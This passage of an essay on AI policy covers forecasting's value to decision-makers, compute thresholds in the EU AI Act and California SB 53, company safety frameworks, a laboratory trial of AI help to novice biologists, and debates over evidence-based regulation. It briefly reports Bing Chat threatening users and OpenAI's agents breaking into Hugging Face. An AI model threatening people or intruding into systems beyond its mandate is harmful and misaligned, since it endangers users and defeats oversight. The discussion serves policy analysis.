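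Studying the policy can therefore be worth more than studying the risk. Suppose everyone agrees on a risk of 10%, but the safeguard is equally likely to halve the loss or to do nothing. Buying it gains 4 if it works and loses 1 if it doesn't. The expected gain is 1.5, so the minister should buy it. If she could find out first whether it works, she would have a 50% chance of avoiding a loss of 1, so the knowledge is worth 0.5. That is twice the value of settling the risk in the first example.

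The reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay who contrasted AI with asteroids goes further and considers probabilities of an AI catastrophe useless. If astronomers were certain that they could deflect every dangerous asteroid, they would put the chance of extinction by asteroid at about 0%, but someone would still need to deflect the asteroids. Analysts avoid mistaking a low forecast for a reason not to act by using a baseline that leaves out mitigation. For climate change they can use business as usual, since companies have little reason of their own to cut emissions. AI has no such baseline, because companies work on controlling it anyway.

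A legislator deciding whether to pass a bill needs to know how the future with the bill would differ from the future without it. In both cases companies will go on making their products controllable for their own reasons, so she does not need to know what would happen if nobody made any effort to do so. The difference between the two futures may be hard to estimate, but it is at least well defined.

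The objection applies more strongly to quoting a single probability for or against a law. A forecaster might put the risk at 1% because she expects strict regulation. If legislators cite that figure as a reason to vote against regulation, they remove the basis for her estimate. Forecasts can also bring about what they predict. Sarma and colleagues cite Moore's law, which began as an observation about the progress of computer chips and became a target because companies believed they would fall behind if they missed it.

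### Forecasts for each option

An obvious fix is to ask for two forecasts, one assuming the policy is adopted and one assuming it isn't. Sarma and colleagues recommend such conditional questions. The chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute, replying to a critic in *Comment on forecasting is way overrated and we should stop*, says they are often the most helpful kind for decision-makers. An agency might ask, for example, how much a given safeguard would reduce the risk of AI-assisted cyberattacks.

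The wording needs care, because a law can look harmful if legislators tend to pass it in dangerous times. Suppose the coming years are equally likely to be calm or dangerous, and a law would halve the risk of a disaster either way.

| | Calm years | Dangerous years |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that Congress passes the law | 10% | 80% |
| Risk of disaster without the law | 2% | 20% |
| Risk of disaster with the law | 1% | 10% |

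A forecaster who knew all this would give a 9% chance of disaster if Congress passes the law and a 5.3% chance if it doesn't. Both forecasts are correct. The first is higher because when Congress passes the law, the years are dangerous eight times out of nine. But a senator who compared the two forecasts would conclude that the law increases the risk, when it halves it. The senator should instead ask what the chances would be if Congress decided by tossing a coin. They would be 5.5% with the law and 11% without it.

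Even a well-worded pair of forecasts is hard to check, because only one of the two futures happens. If Congress passes the law, an organiser can score only the forecast that assumed it would pass. Forecasters could have an excellent record of predicting what happens after laws pass and still be bad at judging what difference the laws make.

There are partial remedies. Reciprocal scoring can reward forecasters on both branches because it compares them with each other, but their agreement doesn't prove that they are right. Comparing American states with different laws could also help, though less so because people in one state use models built under the rules of another. If the NSA had enough staff to review only half of all new models, it could choose them at random and count the serious flaws found in each half after release. Catastrophes are too rare for such a trial to measure, but it could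 show whether reviews lead companies to fix flaws, which is one step in the argument for reviewing models.

Conditional forecasts have another use, which is easily confused with this one. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters to produce 75 questions whose answers would significantly change participants' views about AI risk. They then used conditional forecasts from eight superforecasters to work out how informative each question was about extinction by 2100. They call this the "value of information", but it measures a change in belief about extinction. A question whose answer could move the minister's estimate from 5% to 25% would score well on such a measure, but it would not help her decide whether to adopt the safeguard if the safeguard is justified at any probability above 2%.

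### Planning without agreed odds

In a RAND report, Sarma and colleagues advise governments to use forecasts to structure scenarios rather than to find a single best estimate and plan around it. They recommend choosing scenarios that are plausible, would have serious consequences and have not been adequately prepared for. Their model is defence planning, in which officials prepare for a war over Taiwan or an attack like that of September 11, 2001, even if they consider it unlikely.

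The worked example shows why this is reasonable. A contingency plan costs little compared with a war, so an official who puts the risk at 2% and one who puts it at 20% can both want the plan. They may still disagree about buying more submarines, which cost far more and compete with preparations for other wars. The comparison therefore supports cheap preparation for many AI futures better than expensive commitments to one. People planning for advanced AI are also less sure what they are preparing for than defence planners, who know which country they might fight and roughly what weapons it has.

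Planners who prepare for several futures may still need some forecasts. In a series on scenario planning for AI, the research group Convergence Analysis suggests first testing each strategy in a range of scenarios, so that planners know which probabilities, if any, they need from forecasters.

The number of scenarios grows quickly, however. Convergence Analysis describes a study by Hua and Belfield of how well European competition law would cope with AI. Five sets of assumptions, about matters such as the speed of development and the number of competitors, gave 486 combinations, so Hua and Belfield examined the assumptions mostly one at a time. This can miss interactions between assumptions. For example, the arrival of powerful AI soon might be bad if safety is difficult but good if it is easy. Kilian and colleagues started with 14 variables and more than 15 million combinations. They surveyed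 experts to narrow these to four scenarios, which brings back the reliance on expert forecasts that scenario planning is supposed to reduce.

Sarma and colleagues also want agencies to name in advance the indicators that would make them reconsider their plans. Their examples are AI systems that complete several-week software projects on their own or substantially automate more than half of AI research. Either would cast doubt on plans that assume slow progress. The second would be hard for a government to observe, because the companies hold the best data. It is also ambiguous, because more automation may be needed just to keep progress at its present pace, as Sarma and colleagues note.

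They do not want these indicators to work as trip wires that set off a fixed response. AI has already passed professional exams and mastered tests that were meant to last for years, and no single milestone changed policy dramatically. They think that officials cannot specify the right threshold or response well enough beforehand. This is sensible caution, but it leaves a gap. If an agency reconsiders its plans every time and never changes them, its indicators have had no effect on its decisions. Officials could at least write down which options each indicator would bring into consideration, without promising to choose one. (Some laws and company rules go further and attach duties to thresholds.)

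The advice also varies with the kind of policy. Security measures should respond to what a model can do, even before its release, because a model that can help design a dangerous pathogen is a concern as soon as it exists. Support for research should continue regardless of the forecasts, since stopping and starting is expensive. Governments can wait for visible effects on jobs before expanding retraining programmes and unemployment insurance, but these take years to build, so the groundwork has to start earlier. Sarma and colleagues concede that many of these preparations will not be ready in time if the shortest forecasts are right.

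### Do officials use forecasts?

According to the summary of the RAND report, decision-makers have historically underused forecasts, partly because forecasts do not show how decisions affect outcomes. The summary cites no study for this claim. Most of the public evidence is testimony from people who make forecasts or try to get others to use them.

Some of the harshest critics of forecasting are successful forecasters. *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it* was written by someone who ranked first for about a year on Manifold, a prediction-market website. The writer estimates that donors in the effective altruism movement have spent nearly $100 million on forecasting, and sees hardly any cases in which a forecast led to a demonstrably better decision. The writer credits a malaria charity that the same movement supports with saving about 200,000 lives. Forecasting has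 no similar body of evidence. A researcher who works on a platform for social science predictions replied that they knew of no randomised trials of the effects of forecasts, but were running one.

The Forecasting Research Institute's chief executive shares many of the essay's concerns but disagrees with its conclusion. He says the institute has influenced AI companies' safety policies and advised senior American national security officials, but that he cannot give details because of confidentiality. Outsiders cannot check these claims, and he acknowledges that he has a stake in the matter.

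He does give one public example. Participants in the 2022 tournament predicted that AI systems would soon reach the top of most existing benchmarks. The funder now called Coefficient Giving later invited proposals for better benchmarks, cited the tournament in its announcement and told the institute that the forecasts had played a role. A rough forecast was enough here, because AI did even better on several benchmarks than participants expected, which only strengthened the case for new tests. The decision-maker was a charitable funder, though, so the example is weak evidence about governments.

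Counting changed decisions also somewhat understates the value of forecasts, because a forecast can be worth having even if it confirms the original plan. In the first worked example, the study was worth up to $250 million even though half of the possible results would have left the minister's choice unchanged. But a forecast is worth having only if some possible result would change the plan, so a large collection of useful forecasts should include a fair number that changed a decision.

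Examples may be scarce because forecasters answer the wrong questions. *Bottlenecks to more impactful crowd forecasting* argues that even enthusiastic organisations struggle to get good forecasts on questions relevant to their decisions. Its writer, a forecaster, would not have relied on the results of several such projects, including a well-funded tournament on AI progress, for an important decision. A commenter on *New Open Philanthropy grantmaking program* thinks two funded forecasting platforms have shown too little usefulness to important decision-makers for the money spent on them, and doubts that private influence makes up for it.

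Leaders' unwillingness to use forecasts is another possible explanation. A different commenter on the Manifold forecaster's essay, who has run forecasting companies since 2006, says that none of their more than 150 clients, which included companies, agencies and think tanks, cancelled because the predictions were inaccurate. According to the commenter, clients cancelled because too few employees took part or because leaders ignored the results, including accurate forecasts of product demand and budget overruns, when acting on them would have meant admitting a mistake or giving up some control. The commenter sells forecasts and so has a reason to blame the customers, but if this account is right, better accuracy alone will not make officials use forecasts.

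Critics in the AI safety community make a related complaint about priorities. One admirer of the team behind *AI 2027* thinks the field produces too much forecasting and should spend more time meeting policymakers and preparing plans for a sudden shift in political will. This criticism applies less to Kokotajlo's group now that it has published *AI 2040* and he has testified in the Senate. Some forecasting also takes so little time that it does not have to achieve much to be worthwhile. The organiser of a survey of AI forecasts, in a LessWrong comment on the Manifold forecaster's essay, says the survey's impact is unclear but that setting up the 2026 edition took only 18 hours.

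The founder of the forecasting companies wants donors to study the few organisations that have used forecasts well, and to find ways for leaders to agree beforehand how a forecast will affect a decision. In the worked example, the minister would announce before the study began that she would buy the safeguard if the estimate was above 2%. She could still change her mind, but she would have to explain why in public.

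## Thresholds in laws and company rules

A minister who announces that she will buy a safeguard if the estimated risk is above 2% has set a threshold. Legislators and AI companies have set many thresholds, though they seldom use a probability. Usually a duty or safeguard applies once a model takes more than a certain amount of computing power to train, or once it can do something dangerous. They normally choose the level before any model reaches it, so a threshold depends on a forecast. Thresholds are also a good place to look for analysis that changed what people did, because whoever wrote the rule had to say beforehand what should follow from a result.

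### Computing power as a stand-in for danger

The EU's AI Act decides which general-purpose models need extra scrutiny by counting the simple calculations, called floating-point operations, used to train them. According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, which gives the law as amended up to July 2026, regulators presume that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has "high impact capabilities" and therefore poses a systemic risk. Its developer must then test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

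California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, sets the threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that the total includes any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a developer can't stay under the threshold by training in stages. One of the law's main duties is to publish a framework describing how the developer assesses and manages catastrophic risks. Anthropic, which endorsed the law, has published one.

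A common rule of thumb gives the total:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters in use × tokens of training text

The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its V3 model, released in December 2024, uses 37 billion parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) at a time and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). By these figures, training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the EU threshold.

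These laws rest on a forecast that more computing power produces more capable models, and that more capable models can do more harm. There is good evidence for the first part. The research group Epoch AI calls training compute a useful proxy for capability because it correlates with benchmark performance. The second part is more of a presumption. But computing power has a practical advantage over any test of danger, which can't be run until the model exists. The law firm Pinsent Masons points out that training takes so much planning that a developer should know before the model is finished that it will cross the threshold.

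A fixed compute threshold becomes a worse measure over time, because more models cross it as computing power gets cheaper. Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models above the EU threshold of 10²⁵ operations by June 2025, and *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028. The threshold still captured every frontier model in July 2025, according to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025). If the forecast is right, the threshold will soon also capture many models that are far from the frontier.

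Better training methods let developers reach the same ability with less computing power. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, an ability that takes 10²⁵ operations today would take an eighth of that in two years and a sixty-fourth in four. In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, which it had built on V3. R1 came close to the best American reasoning model then available on several mathematics and programming tests, probably without exceeding the EU threshold. Developers can also train a small model on a large one's answers, or let a finished model spend longer on each question. Neither law counts the computing power a model uses after training.

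Raising the threshold would cover fewer harmless models but miss a larger number of dangerous ones. One alternative is a moving threshold that covers every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* estimates that this would capture a fairly steady 14 to 16 new models a year. However, a model would no longer be covered once a rival trained another with more than ten times the compute, even if the older model could still help with a cyberattack. It might be less of a threat by then if hospitals and power companies had used the time to improve their defences. The European Commission's question-and-answer document *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) allows for this by mentioning society's adaptation as a reason the list of covered models may change.

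Legislators in both the EU and California expected the measure to become outdated. The European Commission can classify a model below the threshold as a systemic risk on other grounds, including after an alert from its scientific panel, and it must amend the threshold when the state of the art requires it. The threshold was still 10²⁵ in July 2026. In the findings of *California SB 53* (2025), the legislature concedes that models from smaller companies or from behind the frontier may pose catastrophic risks later, and that addressing this may require another law.

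How much these errors matter depends on what the threshold triggers. A developer whose harmless model exceeds 10²⁵ operations has to do some testing and paperwork. If the same threshold triggered a ban, the developer would lose the whole product. A crude measure may therefore be good enough for an evidence-seeking policy but much too crude for a prohibition. Under either policy, a dangerous model that stays below the threshold is a worse problem, because regulators may hear of it only after something has gone wrong.

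### What developers must analyse under the EU code

The computing threshold only determines which companies have to analyse their models. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out what the analysis should contain. Signing the code is voluntary, but the duties in the AI Act bind companies either way. According to *AI Act*, a guide by the law firm UGGC Avocats, companies that don't sign must prove their compliance by other means and can expect stricter checks.

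The code's safety chapter requires companies to use scenarios, risk models, forecasts and capability tests. A company must consider at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For each, it must write scenarios, build a risk model from them, test the AI model and estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be. It must also define measurable tiers of dangerous ability, including at least one that its model has not reached, and describe the safeguards each tier would require. If the company judges the remaining risk unacceptable, it may not go ahead until it has reduced the risk.

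The company's most unusual duty is to estimate, for each risk with tiers, when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier it has reached so far. It can give a range or a probability distribution, and may draw on surveys and aggregate forecasts, but it must explain its assumptions. METR (2025) has published a sample framework with a section for these estimates.

Such a forecast could easily improve a company's decisions. Suppose that better protection against theft takes nine months to build, and the company sees a 30% chance of reaching the next tier in that time. If it waits for a test result before building, it has a 30% chance of later having to hold back a finished model or run one without adequate protection. The company might well start now, and its forecast should probably lean towards early dates, because forecasters have often underestimated benchmark scores. Samwald and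 colleagues allow for this in a way, since they want companies to include a safety margin that reflects, among other things, the "historical accuracy of similar assessments".

The code's weakness is how much it leaves to the company. The company can express its estimate of risk as a probability, a word such as "moderate", or a grid entry such as "unlikely" combined with "high" impact. It also decides how many scenarios to write and sets its own standard of acceptable risk, so it could complete every step and still use a standard that no model would fail. The code provides some protection against this by requiring the company to send the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules, its reasons for going ahead and the conditions under which they would no longer hold. An official who saw those conditions arise could demand a new assessment.

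It is hard to tell from outside whether companies comply. CSET thought the safety chapter went far beyond industry practice at the time. However, Anthropic described the required frameworks as building on its existing policy, and OpenAI (2026) presented its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, as an explanation of how its practices align with the new legal requirements. The *Frontier Governance Framework* has tiers for the same four risks as the code. For these two companies, the code may have changed documentation more than safety practices. Meta refused to sign the code. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, assessed eight developers against the code and found public safety frameworks for only five. The other three, the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, would have to change the most to follow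 the code.

For the code's first year, the AI Office could not force anyone to cooperate. In May 2026, The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reported that Commission officials had met Anthropic four or five times about its Mythos model without getting access to it, although the British AI Security Institute had already tested it. OpenAI had voluntarily offered access to a cybersecurity model. Since August 2, the AI Office has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations, order corrections and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

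The European Commission sent its first requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or August 29, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some questions were about safety, security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. The Commission has not named the companies that received them, so the public can't tell whose risk analyses it is examining or whether those analyses are any good.

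Companies also had open questions about what the code means. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) is devoted to who inside a company should be responsible for risk. It separates the people who own a risk from those who oversee it, those who support and monitor the work, and those who provide assurance that the work is sound. The distinction matters if a company concludes from its analysis that a profitable model is too dangerous to sell, because somebody then needs the authority to act on that conclusion. As far as is publicly known, no company has yet withheld or changed a model because of an analysis that the code required.

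### Biology: from risk models to a laboratory trial

AI companies had begun to write their own thresholds before the code existed. They base these on dangerous abilities instead of computing power, because abilities are closer to the harm, although they are harder to measure. In biology, the most important threshold in 2025 was roughly whether a model could significantly help someone with little training make a weapon. Companies can't test this directly, so they have to test single steps and rely on a risk model to connect them to an attack.

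The early tests were mostly about information, the first of the four factors in the risk model for a biological attack. In 2023 Soice and colleagues had students without scientific training question chatbots for an hour, and the chatbots named possible pandemic pathogens and described ways to obtain them. A larger study by OpenAI in 2024 gave 100 people tasks about making a biological threat. Those with GPT-4 wrote slightly more accurate and complete answers than those with only the internet, but the difference could have been due to chance. These studies scored what people wrote, so an analyst using them to estimate the risk of an attack had to assume that people with better written plans would also do better in the laboratory.

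In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards than any of its earlier models. In the company's own trial, participants drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon, and those using Opus 4 scored about 2.5 times as high as those with only the internet. Anthropic could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the threshold, though it had not concluded that it had. It added filters against a narrow class of weapons-related requests and tightened its protection against theft of the model. OpenAI took a similar precaution in July with ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can carry out tasks on a computer.

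In these cases the analysis appears to have changed conduct. Both companies accepted costs, and some inconvenience to legitimate biologists, before anyone was known to have been harmed. They could act on weak evidence because their rules required them to show that a product was safe, and because a filter costs far less than withholding the product.

A much better test of the laboratory step began that June. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with hardly any laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to work with or without AI. For eight weeks they worked alone in an equipped laboratory, without instructions, on tasks that resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. They worked with a harmless virus that biologists use to carry genes into cells.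 The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off.

The trial mainly tested how many participants could complete all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Hong and colleagues had planned for much higher success rates than participants achieved, and a panel of specialists and superforecasters had also predicted much higher rates.

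| Completed the core tasks | With AI | Without AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning assumption | 40.4% | 18.8% | 2.1 |
| Forecast | 27% | 12% | 2.3 |
| Result | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.8 |

The result amounts to four of the 77 people with AI and five of the 76 without. The forecasters clearly misjudged how hard the work was. AI was exceeding forecasts on benchmarks but fell short of the forecast for what beginners could do with it. Experts write the benchmark questions, and they know what to ask and can spot a bad answer, while a novice may be able to do neither. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

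However, nine successes are too few to show how much AI helps. The trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. After the trial, Hong and colleagues therefore combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and that there is about an 86% chance that AI helps at least a little. The interval also includes the forecasters' ratio of 2.3, so although the trial refutes the success rates they predicted, it doesn't rule out the size of the effect they expected.

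For the whole core sequence, the same statistical model gives a ratio of only 1.3, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. Although the chances in a risk model multiply, cubing the 1.4 for the three core tasks, which gives 2.7, would be a mistake. The help varied by task. AI users did better at growing cells, but fewer of them finished assembling the DNA, where the models often produced wrong sequences.

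Members of the AI group were also more likely to start a task, and a larger share of them completed 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. This may matter more for the risk than the success rates, because the expected number of successful attacks is the number of attempts multiplied by the chance that each succeeds. If AI encourages more people to try, or to keep going for longer, the risk can rise even if each attempt is as likely to fail as before. The trial could not measure whether AI has this effect, because participants were paid to turn up.

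The trial also gives little evidence of how much newer models would help. The participants mostly used models from the first half of 2025, and GPT-5 became available only for the last two weeks. Better models might correct the errors in DNA sequences, which are text, sooner than they teach anyone the manual skill of handling cells. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case. However, an attacker would also have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory and join the steps into a complete project, which the participants didn't have to do. By October 2026 nobody had published a comparable laboratory trial with that year's models.

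The participants could use Opus 4 itself, without its filters, and it did not give novices the skills of a virologist. If Anthropic had known this in May 2025, it would probably have needed fewer safeguards. But the results came out nine months after the release, and they still allow for an effect as large as 2.6. "Cannot rule out" seems a defensible standard for putting a narrow filter on a product with millions of users. It would be a poor reason to ban the product, since a developer can rarely rule out a danger completely.

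Developers' judgements of their 2026 models concern a different kind of attacker. In *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026), Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". But it judged that the model had not crossed its next threshold, which covers help with novel chemical or biological weapons. Both statements can be true, because a skilled team might work much faster with AI and still be unable to make anything new. A trial with undergraduates can't confirm or refute either statement. A model can be dangerous and still be below the threshold, so a minister who hears only that it "was not crossed" may underestimate the risk.

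### A "Critical" model and a withdrawn pledge

Within seven months, OpenAI went from classifying a model's cyber ability as a precaution to making a definite finding. In February 2026 it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as "High" in cyber ability, again as a precaution. On August 7 it announced that it could not rule out the top level, "Critical", for its upcoming model GPT-6 Astra, and on September 1 it confirmed the designation, the first of its kind. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model is Critical if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems without human help. The framework requires safeguards for a Critical model during development and for a High model before release.

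The analysis behind the designation changed how OpenAI worked on Astra internally and who could use which abilities, but it did not stop the product. According to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026), the company paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its strengthened controls. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that only a small group of testers would get the model's full cyber abilities, and that the public version refuses advanced cyber requests. OpenAI began to release Astra two days after calling it Critical.

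Even this effect is hard to attribute to the threshold alone. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, and the company might have tightened its controls after that without any framework. The threshold probably affected how OpenAI responded more than whether it responded. It gave OpenAI's staff a published standard to apply, and outsiders could hold the company to that standard.

Anthropic's main change in 2026 was to how it would respond to a bad result. The third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in force since February 24, dropped a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards for a dangerous model. It relies instead on published safety roadmaps and risk reports. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over its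 competitors.

The change can be defended in terms of decision value, because a safeguard that prevents less of a loss is worth the same cost only if the loss is more likely. Suppose a pause by every leading company would prevent half of the loss, and a pause by one would prevent a twentieth because its rivals would soon build the same thing. If pausing costs the company the same in both cases, the loss must be ten times as likely to justify pausing alone. A company that pledges to pause regardless of what its rivals do might also break the pledge the first time it has to honour it, leaving officials who had counted on it worse off than if it had never been made.

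But every company can make the same calculation, and if each one pauses only when it is well ahead, at most one will ever pause, and perhaps none. Lifland and Kokotajlo estimate that the leading company was two months or less ahead of its American rivals in 2025, which doesn't sound like a significant lead. Anthropic would also decide for itself whether its lead was significant. Under the old pledge, it was supposed to stop development if it found a model too dangerous for the available safeguards, whatever competitors did. Now the same finding may lead only to a risk report, which informs the public but leaves governments to decide whether to stop all companies at once.

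## Whether policy can wait for evidence of harm

If AI companies will not promise to stop on their own, governments have to decide when to step in. A common answer is to wait for good evidence. Since 2024, politicians, investors and researchers have called for "evidence-based AI policy", and hardly anyone opposes the idea in those words. But people disagree about what counts as evidence and what governments should do while they have little of it.

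*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) collects several versions of the demand for evidence before regulation. In 2024 a group of US representatives led by Zoe Lofgren opposed a California bill because they saw little scientific evidence that advanced models would cause mass casualties. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, wanted no new rules until researchers understood AI's marginal risk, the danger it adds beyond that of existing technology such as search engines. Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher, and 16 colleagues wanted a high standard of evidence only for "highly committal" policies.

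Standards of evidence differ between fields. Health officials usually rely on trials and observational data, while economic officials also use forecasts because they can't rerun a recession to compare policies. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) take the broader view for AI and count as evidence historical comparisons, models, simulations and deliberate attempts to make a system fail, as well as observed harm.

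The International AI Safety Report, a review by 96 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, sorts the risks by how much evidence there is. Researchers have clear evidence of harm from scams, fake intimate images, biased or false answers and breaches of privacy. For large job losses, AI-assisted hacking or biological attacks, and loss of control, the evidence in early 2025 was partial but growing. A government that acts only on observed harm therefore still has many problems to address. The disagreement over waiting mainly concerns the risks with partial evidence.

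Supporters of evidence-based policy have also proposed ways for governments to get better evidence. Companies and outside evaluators would test models before release and disclose the conditions of the tests, such as whether the company paid the evaluators or could keep a bad result secret. Companies would publish more about their safety practices and track harm after release. The law would protect outside researchers who attack models in good faith to find weaknesses, a practice that many companies' terms of service forbid.

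### Why the evidence may be lopsided

Casper and colleagues also want good evidence, but they object to delaying the rules that would produce it. They give several reasons to expect that existing research misses some harms.

Evidence of harm can be incomplete partly because companies choose what to disclose. In February 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes threatened its users, and Microsoft never published a report on the cause. Some effects are also easier to measure than others. Researchers can find openly hostile statements about a social group, but a model that avoids these may still make subtler negative associations that are harder to detect. Researchers' backgrounds also affect what they test for. Those who have never lived with caste discrimination, for example, are less likely to test for it.

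Money may also play a part. *Smokescreen* (Hiscott, 2025) cites a study of a few prestigious universities in which 88% of AI faculty had at some point worked for or received funding from large technology companies. It also cites a review of 100 prominent AI papers, only 2% of which mentioned any possible harm from the technology.

These are good reasons to expect gaps in the evidence, but they do not show what the missing evidence contains. An unpublished report may describe a trivial fault or a serious one. There are also biases in the other direction. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, for example, people already worried about extinction were probably more willing to spend months debating it.

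Casper and colleagues' strongest reason concerns harms without precedent. Their example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke up in 1986 after nine successful flights. Nine successes are weak evidence of safety, because a shuttle with a 10% chance of disaster on each flight would still survive nine flights 39% of the time (0.9⁹ ≈ 0.39). However, earlier shuttle flights had returned with damaged seals, and engineers had warned about the seals before the launch, so managers had evidence of danger before anyone was hurt. The accident is therefore a good argument for taking near misses and test results seriously, but a weaker one for acting on theory alone.

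Casper and colleagues think the right response to ignorance depends on the kind of rule. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their AI systems, and process regulation limits how they do it. In food law, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, and a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. Not knowing enough about an ingredient may be a reason to delay banning it, but it is a reason to require the label sooner.

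They propose 15 evidence-seeking goals, all of them process rules. Governments would set up AI institutes and register advanced models. Developers would have to document, among other things, what their models are for, how much computing power they use and whether they can shut the models down. They would also assess risks, have outsiders do the same, monitor how people use their models and report incidents. The remaining goals include labelling AI-generated content, protecting whistleblowers and letting courts compare a developer's safety documents with those of its competitors. By their count, the EU had fully met nine goals in February 2025, while the United States and the United Kingdom had each met one, by setting up an institute.

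Lawyers commonly advise companies not to write down the dangers of their products, because an opposing lawyer may later show a jury what they wrote. A company that does not look for dangers can therefore be safer in court than one that does. Requiring companies to document dangers removes that advantage, provided somebody checks the documents.

Casper and colleagues answer two objections. The first is that the goals would burden developers, and they reply that the leading companies have already promised to do much of this. The second is that process rules would lead to stricter ones, and they reply that this would happen only if the new information persuaded legislators. The second reply is slightly too simple, since officials can also misread information or use it selectively. But that risk would be a poor reason for a democracy to avoid gathering the information.

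By mid-2025 the two camps agreed on much. Casper and colleagues had complained that the 2024 proposal by Bommasani and colleagues set only vague milestones, such as a taxonomy of risks, and that five of its 17 authors had not disclosed ties to companies that regulation might affect. A fuller version of the proposal in July 2025 was much more specific and listed such ties. The camps still disagree about whether to restrict a model before the evidence is available.

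In 2024 Transformer, a publication on AI policy, suggested a compromise based on thresholds for dangerous abilities, also known as "if-then commitments". No restriction applies until a model shows the ability in a test, so people who doubt that it will ever appear lose little by agreeing. If a model shows it, the company must act before anyone has suffered harm. This works only if the test measures something close to the danger, and the 2025 laboratory trial with novices showed that written answers can differ greatly from practical results.

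### Tobacco, oil and the ozone layer

Casper and colleagues warn that industries have used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. They quote three claims that the evidence was too weak to justify action, and invite readers to guess the subject of each. One came from a cancer doctor testifying to Congress about tobacco in 1965, one from the physicist Fred Singer arguing against climate action in 1990, and one from Lofgren's group writing about AI in 2024.

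The similarity is striking but proves little, because calling evidence insufficient is honest when it is true. By 1965, the evidence on tobacco was sufficient. According to Bommasani and colleagues' history, researchers in the 1950s published strong evidence linking smoking to lung cancer. A 1954 study by the American Cancer Society found a 52% higher death rate among smokers. The US Surgeon General formally linked cigarettes to lung cancer in 1964, and the first required warning, a single line on the packet, came in 1966. Meanwhile, tobacco companies had confirmed the danger in their own research and paid for public statements that stressed uncertainty.

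A government that followed the rule "act once harm is measured" would have acted on tobacco years earlier. Officials did not act on the evidence they had, and companies hid other evidence. The comparison with tobacco therefore fits AI harms that people already suffer, such as fraud or discrimination, and dangers that companies find in their own tests and keep secret. It does not fit human extinction, because there is no harm yet to measure.

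Fossil fuels are a closer parallel, because the warnings came before most of the damage. In 1968 a report for the American Petroleum Institute linked rising carbon dioxide to melting ice caps and rising seas. ExxonMobil's researchers later modelled future warming with an accuracy that Bommasani and colleagues put at 63% to 83%, while the company told the public that such projections were speculative. A government that waited to observe the damage would have lost decades in which to act. However, these projections, like estimates of asteroid risk, rested on well-tested physics, and forecasts about superintelligent machines do not.

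A prediction can help produce evidence, as it did with the ozone layer. Casper and colleagues quote the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, who write that scientists looked for damage because someone had predicted it. In 1978, seven years before scientists reported the hole over Antarctica, the United States banned most aerosol sprays that used the suspected chemicals. This precaution was cheap because manufacturers could use other propellants. Stopping the development of advanced AI would cost far more, so it would need a stronger case.

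AI leaders also differ from tobacco executives, who denied the danger of their product. The Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance of AI's future going very badly at one in four. Hiscott mentions a cynical interpretation, that such warnings present the companies as the only people able to solve the problem. Even so, legislators can't simply assume that the industry is hiding the danger, because some of its leaders warn of it publicly.

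### California's two attempts

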